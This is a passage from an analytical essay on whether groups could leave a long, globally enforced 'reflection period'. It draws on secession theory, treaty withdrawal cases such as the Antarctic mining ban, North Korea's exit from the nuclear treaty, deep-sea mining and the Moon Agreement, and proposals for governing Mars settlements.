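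Repeat votes can push either way, depending on who has to win twice. Suppose a province has a 30 per cent chance of voting to leave each time it is asked, and it votes once a decade. If one win is enough, the chance that it will leave within a century is about 97 per cent:

*1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97*

If it must win two votes in a row, the chance falls to about 50 per cent. Real votes are not independent like this, since people remember the last campaign, but supporters of leaving still have to win only once. Unlimited votes also let a province renew its threat to leave whenever it wants something. A long gap after a failed vote, a second vote to confirm a successful one, and a right to come back would all reduce the problem.

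In October 2026 Alberta tried a version of the two-vote approach, asking its voters whether to stay in Canada or pursue a binding referendum on leaving. CBS News' *Alberta voters reject move toward separation from Canada in referendum* (2026) notes that a vote for the second option would have begun a process towards separation without being a vote for independence. About 75 per cent chose to stay, according to the preliminary count in BNN Bloomberg's *‘I will honour this mandate’* (2026). The premier, Danielle Smith, then urged separatists to give the federal government another chance and promised not to hold another referendum on separation while she was in office, though her promise does not bind her successors. The vote let separatists show how much support they had without starting a break-up.

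The division of assets probably matters most, because it decides whether leaving is profitable. Suppose a province pays 50 a year more into the common budget than it gets back. If secession ended those payments, the province would gain 50 a year by leaving, and its delegates could demand concessions worth nearly that much for staying. If it had to keep paying 45 a year for several decades, it would gain only 5 a year, and a threat to leave would be a better sign that it really objected to something.

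Wellman accepts payments of this kind. He compares secession to divorce, where a rich spouse may leave but may have to support the poorer one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that courts can enforce a divorce settlement, whereas nobody can make an independent state keep paying. A world authority might have that power, but it would keep the money and so gain by setting the payment too high, like the majority in James Buchanan and Faith's model. Instead, an independent body could hold a deposit that every member pays on joining, and return it over time to those that leave on fair terms.

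A community whose members are being killed cannot wait ten years and vote twice. The rules could therefore offer two routes: a slow one for any group that wants to leave, as Wellman would allow, and a fast one for victims of the injustices on Allen Buchanan's list. Provinces that wanted to leave quickly would then try to describe their complaints as persecution, and a court would have to decide which claims were true. If the authority appointed the judges, the provinces with the strongest claims would have little reason to trust the court.

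## What happened when states could leave agreements to hold back?

States have long written exit procedures like these into treaties, with notice periods, conditions and deliberate delays. Most treaties cover everyday matters such as trade or transport, but in a few, states agree to hold back from something hard to undo. Those few are the closest available evidence of how a reflection period with a way out might work.

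### Exit clauses as insurance

Leaving a treaty is more routine than the famous cases suggest. Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counts roughly 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, or about 25 a year, though some of those states were only moving to a newer treaty on the same subject.

Helfer compares an exit clause to insurance against a treaty that turns out to be too burdensome. Like Allen Buchanan, he thinks the option to leave can persuade uncertain governments to join, and he adds that it may lead them to promise more. But it also lets them leave as soon as the promise becomes inconvenient, which can weaken cooperation. Helfer thinks a state that can leave has more influence while it stays, and Hirschman made a similar point about citizens.

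Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied how states design withdrawal clauses, using a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. They found that negotiators adapt the notice period and other conditions to the problem rather than just copying a standard clause. This makes sense, because a country that loses a trading partner can look for another, while a country whose neighbour leaves an arms treaty may need time to prepare its defences.

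### Antarctica's delayed way out

In 1988, governments finished negotiating an agreement that would have allowed regulated mining in Antarctica. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* recounts that Australia and France decided not to bring it into force and pushed for a ban. Their refusal helped to produce a stronger agreement, the environmental protocol that governments adopted in Madrid in 1991.

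Article 7 of the protocol bans all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban has no time limit, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, though people often call it a fifty-year ban. Until 2048, the protocol can change only if every consultative party agrees, according to an official British note on the *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013). Consultative parties are the states with a vote on Antarctic affairs, which most of them earned by doing research there.

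From 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect, any consultative party can call a review conference. Article 25, which appears in full on the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty*, sets out what would have to happen before anyone could leave:

1. A majority of all the parties votes to change the ban. It must include three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991, which means at least 20 of them.
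2. The change includes a binding legal system for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions.
3. Three-quarters of the current consultative parties ratify the change, including all 26 of the earlier ones.
4. If the change has not taken effect within three years of the vote, any party may give notice, and it leaves two years later.

Any of the 26 can block a change at the third step by refusing to ratify it, but the fourth step then lets states that wanted the change leave. Even if the conference met and voted in 2048, no state could leave before 2053. The United States rejected an earlier draft that would have let one country keep the ban in place forever. It agreed to sign after negotiators added this right to leave, which fits Helfer's idea of insurance.

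A single unhappy state can't use this route, because at least 20 of the 26 must first vote for a change. The clause therefore protects a frustrated majority, whereas the philosophers' rights to secede mainly protect minorities. A reflection period with the same clause would not help the mountain province unless most of the world already agreed with it.

No state has left the Antarctic protocol, and none could yet have used Article 25 to do so. According to ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty*, the parties have consistently reaffirmed the ban on mining. They did so again in the Helsinki Declaration, although Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* notes that the declaration is not binding and that the ban is not immune to pressure. So far, members have given up very little by keeping the ban, since mining under the ice would be extremely expensive. A sharp rise in metal prices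 or much cheaper machinery would be a better test of the ban.

### Three months' notice

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has a much quicker exit. It recognises five states as nuclear powers, and every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article X lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The member must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain the events, but it can leave even if no one else finds the explanation convincing.

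North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. Inspectors later found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and they asked to visit two more sites. In March 1993, North Korea responded by giving the required three months' notice that it would leave. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. The next year, it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

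That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving after all. It argued that it had to give only one more day's notice because it had given the rest ten years earlier. The other members never settled whether this was valid. In October 2006, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

North Korea won fuel and promises by threatening to leave the treaty in 1993, much as the mountain province might use its metal deposit to win a vote. The other side also gained, because the plutonium programme stayed frozen for about eight years. Three months' notice was far too short for other governments to agree on how to respond if North Korea did leave. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, after North Korea had tested missiles and spent more than three years outside the treaty.

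More countries have acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than by leaving it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not officially confirm it. A stricter withdrawal clause (Article X) might have hindered North Korea, but it would not have affected those three, and it might have persuaded other countries to stay out.

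The treaty also had an initial term of 25 years, because some governments, including Italy and West Germany, had resisted making a permanent promise. In 1995, the members extended it indefinitely. They kept the right to leave, but no future conference has to vote on whether the treaty should continue. A reflection period that began as a 25-year trial could become permanent in the same way.

### A holdout on the seabed

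The United States never joined the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The convention makes the seabed beyond national waters, and its minerals, the common heritage of humankind. No state may claim any of it, and a company needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority, to which all the convention's members belong, to mine there. Members can leave the convention on a year's notice without giving a reason.

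Much of the interest is in nodules, potato-sized lumps on the Pacific floor that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. They grow a few millimetres every million years, so a mined field will not grow back on any human timescale.

President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention, largely because of its rules on mining. In 1994, governments weakened the rules by rewriting many of them. Antsygina explains in *The ISA’s Proposed Advisory Opinion and the Obligations of State Parties* that they had realised the system would struggle without the countries most likely to mine. Most other rich countries then joined, but the US Senate never approved the convention, so the members still lacked the country they most wanted.

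The Authority has not yet permitted any commercial mining, because its members are still arguing about the rules. By the end of July 2026, 46 countries, about a quarter of the membership, had called for a moratorium or precautionary pause, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Greenpeace International (2026) names Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of Congo as new supporters.

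Meanwhile, the United States has opened its own route to mining in international waters. In April 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14285* (2025), which told officials to speed up licences and permits under a 1980 law. Congress had passed that law as a stopgap, hoping it would encourage a treaty. The legal analysis *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure* reports that the responsible agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), had received more than ten applications by late January 2026.

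The American government argues that the convention's mining rules do not bind a country that never joined. It also denies that the rules have become customary law, which is unwritten and binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Many members disagree and consider any mining outside the Authority unlawful.

By late 2026, the American route was advancing slowly. At the Authority's meeting in July, the United States stressed that it had only announced that it had received applications. In September, NOAA certified an exploration application from the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) calls this the first such certification since Trump took office and announces a lawsuit against it. In November, the company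 was still waiting for its exploration licence and mining permit and expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

The United States did award its first deep-sea exploration leases that month, but they cover its own federal waters, where it does not need the Authority's permission. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, about 19 cents an acre. On 30 November, a federal court halted the administration's Pacific mining plans because regulators had failed to assess the risks to endangered marine life (Common Dreams, *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US*, 2026). A holdout's own courts may therefore restrain it,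 though its legislature can change the laws they apply.

### Who can restrain an outsider?

The Metals Company has pursued seabed mining both inside and outside the agreement. Its subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority, and it has asked the United States for permission to explore and mine many of the same areas, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). In July 2025, the Authority opened an inquiry into whether the company was keeping to its contracts. The subsidiaries responded by taking the Authority to an international tribunal.

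In July 2026, the Authority's Council extended one of these contracts anyway. Several members insisted that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry, but Greenpeace, which campaigns against seabed mining, complained that the Council had rewarded the company. Greenpeace also argued that the American applications drew on data collected under the Authority's contract. If so, the company used its work under the agreement to prepare for mining outside it.

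The members do have some power over the Americans, because the applicants lack much of the equipment and expertise they need. One applicant listed four suitable ships, all registered in member countries (the Bahamas, the Cook Islands or New Zealand). *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure* names ships, firms and universities from 18 member countries that have links to the applications. It argues that those countries have a duty to stop these ships, firms and universities from helping the applicants, and that most members have not begun to pass the necessary laws.

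Antsygina is more doubtful about how far this duty extends. Canada, for example, might have to control the American subsidiary of a Canadian firm, although company law generally treats a subsidiary as separate from its parent. But she thinks members could make the mining unprofitable by denying the companies insurance, ports and buyers. Wang (2026), in *Combating unregulated mining*, points to a precedent in fishing, where port controls and market restrictions have pressured countries that never joined the relevant agreements.

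The members have not agreed to use this power. In July 2026, they considered asking the tribunal what they must do about minerals mined outside the system. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 30 July 2026* (2026) reports that Germany, the African Group and others supported the idea in principle, while Australia, Canada and others thought it premature. The Assembly asked for more work on the question.

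Some duties may also apply to a country that never joined. In *The plume carries no flag*, Mathlouthi (2026) separates the convention's rules about who gets the minerals from its duties to prevent pollution and assess environmental damage in advance. Mathlouthi argues that customary law applies these environmental duties to every country, partly because clouds of sediment drift beyond the licensed area. The paper goes too far in stating that the United States has already begun to license commercial mining, but the distinction is useful. A province that left the jurisdiction of a reflection period could likewise stop paying into its common fund and still have a duty not to harm its neighbours.

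Whether anyone could enforce that duty would depend on what the province needed from outside. If its ships required foreign engines or fuel, other provinces could refuse to sell them. Once it could build and supply the ships alone, a boycott would have little practical effect.

### An easy exit from the Moon

The Moon Agreement of 1979 applies the idea of common heritage to the Moon and the other bodies of the solar system. It goes further than the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which already barred states from claiming territory there. Under Article 11, members promise to set up an international system to govern the use of the Moon's resources when that use is about to become feasible. This postponed the hardest question until people would know more about mining the Moon but might also have more money at stake.

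The United States, Russia and China never joined the Moon Agreement. The L5 Society, a group that wanted people to live in space, campaigned against it in the United States because members feared it would discourage private investment. By 2022, only 18 states belonged, and none of them could send people to the Moon on its own.

A member of the Moon Agreement can leave on one year's notice without giving a reason. Saudi Arabia gave notice in January 2023, and its exit a year later left 17 members. Six months before giving notice, it had signed the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of non-binding principles that accept extracting resources in space. Many observers connected the two decisions, though signing the accords did not force Saudi Arabia to leave, since Australia has signed them and is still a member of the Moon Agreement.

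Saudi Arabia's departure changed almost nothing on the Moon, because nobody was mining there. It made the promised system slightly less likely, because a country with money to invest in space had shown that it preferred a different approach. The absence of the three main space powers mattered much more. They disliked the agreement's main idea or saw no need for it, and being able to leave easily had not persuaded them to join.

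### Keeping the benefit of other people's restraint

Leaving is especially tempting when a country can stop holding back but still benefit from the restraint of others. Economists call this free-riding.

Suppose ten countries agree to stop polluting a shared sea. Holding back costs each country 5, and each country's restraint is worth 2 to every one of the ten, itself included. If all ten hold back, each gains 20 and pays 5, so it ends up with 15. If one country leaves, it pays nothing and still gains 18 from the other nine. It is 3 better off, while each of the others drops to 13. But if all ten leave for the same reason, the sea stays polluted and each country gains nothing.

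A country might stay because it expects others to follow it out. If one other country follows, eight are still holding back and the first to leave gets 16, which is more than the 15 it would get by staying. If two follow, it gets only 14. So a country considering leaving has to guess how many others will follow.

Xu (2023), in *Strategic Exits in Stochastic Partnerships*, models a project run by two partners, either of whom can leave at any time. Whoever leaves first stops paying but keeps part of the benefit for as long as the other carries on. The remaining partner then faces higher costs and may give up too.

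Surprisingly, a more valuable project can make both partners worse off. In a simplified version with fixed payoffs, running the project costs each partner 20 if both stay, or 60 if one runs it alone. The project initially gives each partner 55, so each has a net gain of 35 if both stay. Neither leaves, because the other would lose 5 by continuing alone and would stop, leaving both with nothing.

Now suppose the benefit rises to 70. Together the partners would make 50 each. But if one leaves, the other still makes 10 by continuing alone, so the project survives. The leaver contributes nothing and still gets, say, 80 per cent of the benefit, which is 56. Each partner therefore wants to leave first. If each is equally likely to do so, they expect an average of 33 each, less than the 35 each made when the project was worth less.

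The more convinced people are that a reflection period is worth keeping, the more confidently a group can leave and expect everyone else to continue. An authority might want to warn that one departure would make the whole arrangement collapse, but nobody would believe this if the remaining members plainly had good reasons to stay.

In Xu's model, a larger group can be more stable than a smaller one. In one numerical example, groups of 3, 7 and 16 hold together, but a group of 8 does not. A member can leave the group of 8 knowing that the other 7 will stay. In the group of 16, one departure would set off others until only 7 members remained, so no member wants to leave first. Real governments could hardly calculate this so precisely, but the example shows why recruiting one more member could weaken an agreement.

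Some evidence suggests that departures spread. In *Hello, Goodbye*, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2019) studied 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945 and found about 200 withdrawals. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, and when other states had already left. Nationalism at home was not the main cause, though it was a popular explanation after Britain voted to leave the European Union. The study covers organisations of every kind, so it offers little evidence of how states behave when they have promised to hold back from something irreversible. States may also leave together because the same event upset them all, not because one departure caused another.

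Both explanations could apply to the withdrawals from the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave the required six months' notice that they would leave. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and had used such mines in Ukraine. They left more out of fear than to benefit from other countries' restraint. With Russia outside the treaty, keeping the promise felt dangerous, and governments still in the treaty could see their neighbours reaching the same conclusion.

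### From decades to centuries

These cases give Helfer's insurance argument some support. An exit option helped bring the United States into the Antarctic protocol, and a limited first term made the nuclear treaty easier for some governments to accept. But the Moon Agreement had one of the easiest exits and attracted very few members, and the seabed convention gained most of its rich members after changing its main terms. For a reflection period, an exit clause would probably persuade governments that liked the idea but feared committing themselves, but it would do little to attract a government that wanted to settle other stars soon.

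The threat of staying out or leaving also changed what other countries would accept. The countries that benefited were mostly powerful, and they won their biggest concessions before they joined. North Korea was poor, but it benefited because it could frighten its neighbours. None of the four agreements shows a weak state using exit to correct an injustice, which is the main reason many people would want a right to leave. Other treaties may include such cases, but these four give little reason to think that a right to leave would help the mountain province.

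North Korea is the only country in the four cases that left and then did what the agreement had forbidden, so the evidence on whether exit destroys the restraint comes from a single case. Its departure did serious damage, but other countries did not rush to leave in the next few years. South Korea and Japan, which had the most to fear, stayed in the treaty, partly because the United States had promised to defend them. That outcome depended on a protector that could reassure the neighbours.

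Low rates of departure can also be misleading, because states may stay in agreements that require little they would not have done anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties for this reason. Members have kept the Antarctic mining ban while mining there made no commercial sense, and members of the Moon Agreement have given up mining that nobody could yet do. A reflection period would require much more, especially of people who could reach other stars and believed they already knew what to do there.

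These treaties are also very young compared with a reflection period of ten thousand years. The nuclear treaty has been in force for 56 years and the Antarctic protocol for 28. Even if only one member left every fifty years, 200 would leave over ten thousand years. Technology would also change how much states give up by holding back, as it is already doing on the seabed, so a promise that was easy to keep at first could become very hard to keep centuries later. The treaty record is a much better guide to a reflection lasting a few years.

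Treaties also bind governments, which have no world police above them. The Security Council can authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto the decision. A reflection authority with its own troops might be able to stop a departure that no treaty body could prevent, so the rate at which states leave treaties could overestimate how often they would leave a reflection period. But a religious community or a company might want to leave even when its government was content to stay, and treaties give little evidence about how often that would happen.

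After North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, other states could still impose sanctions, strengthen their defences and try to negotiate its return. If a fleet left for another star during a reflection period, they might not get another chance to stop it.

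## Could space settlement provide a real way out?

People may be living on the Moon or Mars long before anyone can send a fleet to another star. NASA, the Chinese space agency, the United Arab Emirates and SpaceX all hope to send people to Mars. On a single governed planet, dissenters would have no neighbour to flee to. A settlement on Mars might give them one, as West Germany was for East Germans. How useful it would be to them depends largely on who governed it.

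### Mars for the Martians

The astrobiologist Jacob Haqq-Misra wants to decide this before anyone arrives. In *The Transformative Value of Liberating Mars* (2014), he proposed making Mars independent from the start, under five provisions:

1. People who settle permanently on Mars give up every citizenship they hold on Earth and become citizens of Mars. They cannot represent any group on Earth or acquire wealth there.
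2. Governments, companies and individuals on Earth cannot trade with Mars or interfere with its political, cultural, economic or social development.
3. Scientists from Earth may keep exploring Mars if they do not interfere with its civilisation. The two planets may share research and information only for mutual scientific or educational goals.
4. Only citizens of Mars decide how to use its land, and nobody from Earth may own any of it.
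5. Whatever people bring from Earth belongs to Mars for good, and nobody on Earth may demand resources from Mars.

Under Haqq-Misra's proposal, if a SpaceX crew landed first, its members would stop being Americans, their equipment would become Martian property, and SpaceX could no longer tell them what to do. If a Chinese crew arrived later, the two crews would have to settle any land dispute themselves. Haqq-Misra hopes that scattered settlements would slowly grow into a civilisation with its own governments, economies and cultures.

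Haqq-Misra's reason is moral. He thinks humanity already knows how to deal with problems like climate change but lacks the moral insight to do it. Such insight can come from an experience that changes what a person wants. He imagines a concert violinist who goes to an improvised rock concert against her will and then gives up classical music for jazz. A second civilisation might change humanity's preferences in a similar way, though he admits he cannot predict how. He wants to act early because he thinks that once Earth's interests are established on Mars, they will be very hard to remove.

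A planet that had developed separately for several centuries would be a more independent check on the reflection period's conclusions than a self-governing province. The province would share the rest of the world's films, markets and universities, so its philosophers might make the same mistakes as everyone else's.

Mars would still be only one planet, and an unusual one. If it had no prisons after two hundred years, people on Earth might conclude that Martians had found a better way to treat criminals, when the reason could be that a settlement of five thousand people could not spare anyone to be a guard. The first settlers would also be a poor sample of humanity, because they would all be volunteers who had chosen to leave everything behind.

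The provisions would also weaken Mars as a check because it would have no taxes or trade to withhold from Earth. A province can pressure an authority by threatening to take both elsewhere, but Mars could influence Earth only by example or by taking people in.

Those people might not be able to come back. A settler who hated Mars would no longer be a citizen of any country on Earth, and the provisions do not oblige any country to readmit her. She would have the same problem as the girl in the mountain province, but would have to travel much farther to leave. Foreign embassies could shelter the girl, but the ban on interference might prevent them from sheltering anyone on Mars.

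An independent Mars could also keep out inspectors. The authority running a reflection period could then check whether Martians were preparing to do anything irreversible only if they agreed. Independence on these terms would therefore free Martians from Earth's jurisdiction and, in practice, from the restraint on irreversible actions.

Settlers might decide to terraform Mars, giving it a more Earth-like climate. Koeppel, Roelofs and Vrech (2026) warn in *What We Could Lose Trying to Make Mars Habitable* that this could erase the record in the planet's rock and ice before scientists have read most of it. The loss would be permanent but would leave most of humanity's long-run future open, so a narrow ban on irreversible acts might not cover it. People on Earth would still have lost something important without having any say in the decision.

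### From independence to shared rules

Haqq-Misra has kept his original plan as an ideal while working on more modest ones. *A Pragmatic Approach to Sovereignty on Mars* (2015), which he wrote with Sara Bruhns, proposes that each group of settlers could occupy a limited plot and hold exclusive economic rights there, without claiming sovereignty. Some land would become planetary parks. Settlers would stay under the law of their home country, and diplomats or temporary tribunals drawn from other settlements would handle disputes. A Mars Secretariat would help the settlements communicate but have little power of its own.

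His 2022 book *Sovereign Mars* returned to the five provisions and made some stricter. Scientists from Earth would now need the Martian state's permission and would have to include Martian colleagues. But the book also adopted three working assumptions: governments will not hand control to a world space agency, some will refuse any treaty requiring them to share the proceeds of space, and new space treaties will fail because major powers will stay out.

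Haqq-Misra has since acknowledged that an independent Mars is unlikely. In *A Model for Economic Freedom on Mars* (2024), he writes that it would need a benefactor with long-term altruistic ambitions, and that Earth and Mars are much more likely to share one economy. He also concedes that forcing their economies apart could undermine economic freedom. *Sovereignty on Mars* (2025) suggests borrowing from the law of the sea instead. Each settlement could have a zone where only it could extract resources, and the land beyond would stay open to everyone. Settlers could develop these rules through common practice, as sailors and coastal states did, without waiting for a treaty.

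In the latest version, *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars*, Ferguson and Haqq-Misra (2026) move further from independence. They assume that everyone on Mars will remain under an existing country's jurisdiction, and ask how rival settlements could work together. Their models are the bodies that coordinate the world's telecommunications and post. Twenty European states founded the telecommunications body in 1865 so that telegraph networks would work across borders, and it has survived two world wars.

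Ferguson and Haqq-Misra propose separating a survival layer of technical standards from an operational layer of economic and political rules. If one settlement's air supply failed, its neighbours could help only if they were listening on the right radio channel and their emergency equipment fitted its ports. Even rival settlements would have reason to agree on such standards, because any of them might need rescuing.

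This plan is more believable, but it gives up what made the original attractive, which was independence from the settlers' old government. Common standards could, however, make it easier for individuals to leave a settlement. If a settler's spacesuit fits the airlock of the settlement next door, she has somewhere to go if her own becomes unbearable. The independent Mars of 2014 would give settlers more freedom as a group but would do less to help one of them leave.

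### Who controls the air?

A settler would need a way out of her settlement because somebody else would control the air she breathed. Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, has written about this problem for nearly two decades. In *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* (2008), he argued that the lethal conditions in space would require far more safety rules than people have accepted anywhere on Earth. He also argued that people would depend on each other so much that whoever was in charge would have many ways to control them. He feared that even the laws needed to protect freedom could become a kind of despotism.

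Oxygen is his clearest example. A person who walks out of a village on Earth can still breathe even if the village council disapproves, but on Mars she would need a suit, a supply of oxygen and another settlement to walk to. In James Buchanan and Roger Faith's model of secession, rulers can tax people more heavily when leaving is harder, so they could take nearly everything from people who would suffocate if they left.

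In *The Meaning of Liberty Beyond Earth* (2015), Cockell distinguishes tyranny that outsiders impose on a group from tyranny that develops within it. Distance protects settlers from invading armies and foreign police, but it also leaves them alone with their own leaders. Those leaders would often have a real safety reason for their rules, since a riot that broke a wall on Mars could let the air out. Settlers would find it hard to tell whether a rule was needed for safety or only served to keep the leaders in power.

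The political scientist Julian Waller expects authoritarian rule to be the norm. Waller, in *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance in the Space Domain* (2024), gives three reasons:

- The first settlers would arrive as a crew with a commander, like people on a military base or a polar expedition, and might keep that structure for a long time.
- If a company ran the settlement, its executives and board would make the decisions, and residents would not elect them.
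- Settlers could not leave, and their companions might see criticism as a threat to everyone's survival, so most would keep quiet.

Waller takes this last argument from Hirschman, though it is harsher than anything in Hirschman's studies of emigration. East Germans who stayed could at least imagine crossing the border. Waller compares company-run settlements with the British and Dutch East India Companies, which governed territory and used force while answering to distant governments. Messages travel much faster now than in the seventeenth century, but he thinks enforcing Earth's laws from such a distance would still cost too much.

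His conclusion is less alarming than it sounds, because he counts any political order other than an electoral democracy as authoritarian. An Antarctic research station would qualify, though most people who work at one are not living under tyranny. But those workers go home when their contracts end, which gives the station's managers a reason to treat them decently, whereas a settler on Mars would have no set date for going home.

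Waller mostly describes settlements of tens or hundreds of people. He accepts that the pressure on critics might ease a little as leaving becomes difficult rather than impossible. A city of a million with several neighbours might be governed quite differently, if the first crew's habits have not become permanent by then.

Dependence can also give ordinary settlers some power. If only two people in a settlement of a hundred could repair the oxygen plant, the commander would need them more than almost any government needs a citizen, and they could bargain by refusing to work. In *Dissent, Revolution and Liberty Beyond Earth* (2016), a collection edited by Cockell, the philosopher James Schwartz argues that lunar workers should be allowed to strike. But the two engineers could also threaten everyone else's oxygen supply to get what they wanted, and a commander with reliable repair robots would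 not need to bargain with them.

Cockell calls his own answer freedom engineering. In an interview for Space Settlement Progress' *Freedom Engineering in Space*, he recommends several oxygen plants spread across a settlement, greenhouses that also produce oxygen, and more than one company that can carry people away. He would limit cameras and microphones, even though they might help engineers monitor the building. When the interviewer asked about cost, he replied that a safe settlement would need spare oxygen plants anyway.

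In the 2016 collection, the writer Stephen Baxter also suggests vehicles that settlers could easily use to travel and live away from the main base. This would give them a little of the freedom that the Mbuti had when they moved camp. Cockell notes in the same book that fleeing requires both a spacecraft and another settlement to go to, so it may be impossible in the early years.

These measures would help most if designers included them from the start. Cockell warns that it may be hard to free an isolated population once a ruler controls it. He does not think tyranny is inevitable, but he recommends assuming that it will appear and building checks against it, as he explains in a description of his book *Interplanetary Liberty* on a blog run by Zeringue (2022). In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford (2022) also looks to institutions to reduce the risks of expanding into space. Both approaches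 are reasonable, but a group fleeing in a hurry would have little time or money to follow them and would take whatever habitat it could get.

### Whose law would settlers live under?

Settlers who escaped local tyranny would still have a government on Earth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which 115 countries have joined, lets all states explore and use space freely. Article II bars any country from claiming Mars or any part of it as national territory, but two other articles would keep settlers tied to the countries they came from.

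Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies and other private groups do in space. The state must authorise their activities and provide "continuing supervision". Under Article VIII, a state keeps jurisdiction and control over the objects it registers and the people aboard them. If an American company built a town on Mars, the town would therefore still be under American law, even though the United States would not own the ground beneath it.

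Frans von der Dunk, a professor of space law, compares life in space to life at sea, where sailors follow the law of the country whose flag their ship flies. The same rule applied to the Apollo astronauts when they left their spacecraft to walk on the Moon. In Popular Science's *Should Mars Be Independent, Or Just A Colony Of Earth?*, he doubts that American settlers could avoid this rule by announcing that they were no longer citizens, because "it's not for you to decide."

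These rules fit a crew better than a town. It is less clear how they would apply to a woman who was born on Mars in a house made from Martian rock and had never been aboard a spacecraft. She would probably inherit her parents' citizenship, but the link to a launching state would look more artificial with each generation.

Haqq-Misra considers his plan consistent with the treaty, and in some respects it is, since a government could choose to give its equipment away and let its citizens go. But Article I provides for free access to all areas of celestial bodies, which seems to conflict with giving Martians sole control over the use of land. Governments would probably have to agree on a new interpretation or even a new treaty, and Haqq-Misra himself works on the assumption that new space treaties will fail.

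Settlers might try to opt out by voting for independence. In *Can a Referendum Solve Problems of Shared Sovereignty on Mars?*, Zhu and Haqq-Misra (2025) think a government that had paid for a settlement might refuse to recognise the result, as Spain did when Catalonia voted in 2017. They recommend agreeing on the conditions for independence before anyone leaves Earth, and they prefer Canada's approach to Spain's. A government could also offer partial self-government, which might satisfy many settlers without full independence.

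If a Mars settlement declared independence anyway, its home country would struggle to send troops, because the journey is generally practical only once every 26 months, when the planets are well placed. Zhu and Haqq-Misra expect the home country to use sanctions, cyberattacks or the disabling of satellites instead. The settlement would be much harder to invade than Catalonia but much easier to cut off from essential supplies, at least until it could make its own food, medicine and spare parts.

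The Outer Space Treaty already makes each member country responsible for its own settlers. If the world's governments had agreed to enforce a reflection authority's limits, moving to Mars would therefore not release anyone from them. Any member may withdraw from the treaty on a year's notice, however, which could weaken this arrangement. Some legal scholars think the treaty's ban on territorial claims would bind a country even after it left, because the ban has become customary law, but others disagree.

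### Who decides which rockets fly?

Settlers would first need a rocket, and very few organisations can provide one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that SpaceX carries out five of every six American launches. A group that wanted to leave Earth today would have to ask SpaceX or one of a handful of other companies and governments.

That list could get shorter. In Forethought's podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), released in November, researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once Starship, its largest rocket, is flying. They also consider whether the United States could use that lead to lock rivals out of space.

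A 99 per cent share of launch capacity would not by itself keep other countries out of space. If all other countries together can launch 1,000 tonnes a year, and American capacity grows to 99,000 tonnes, the United States has 99 per cent of the total. The others can still launch 1,000 tonnes, which might be enough for a small settlement. To keep them out, the United States would have to stop their rockets or take the places they wanted to go.

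Space-based interceptors might help stop settlers from leaving. Parrack and Davidson discuss the ones planned for Golden Dome, an American missile defence project. An interceptor that could hit a missile soon after launch could presumably also hit a rocket full of settlers. Using it that way would violate the Outer Space Treaty's promise of free access, but the treaty bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit.

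Parrack and Davidson consider several ways rivals could respond, including jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and attacks on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to dominate space but hold back from using it. He may well be right, given the risk of war between nuclear powers. But a group hoping to leave would then depend on the restraint of successive US governments, possibly for generations.

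Leaving through space settlement might also depend on a company's restraint. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Cambridge, 2026) compares today's dominant space firms with the chartered companies of earlier centuries. As governments come to rely on such firms, they have less incentive to regulate them, and the firms gradually take on some of the work of governing. Reform has usually come only after a crisis. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires the American government to supervise SpaceX, but it may do so leniently when it needs SpaceX to reach orbit.

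A world authority would have even more reason to control launches. Rockets are large and loud and leave from a few sites, so watching them is one of the easiest ways to enforce a ban on settling other stars. But if the authority could stop any launch, people could leave for space only with its permission. If some launches could get past it, space would offer a real way out, but the authority could not guarantee the pause.

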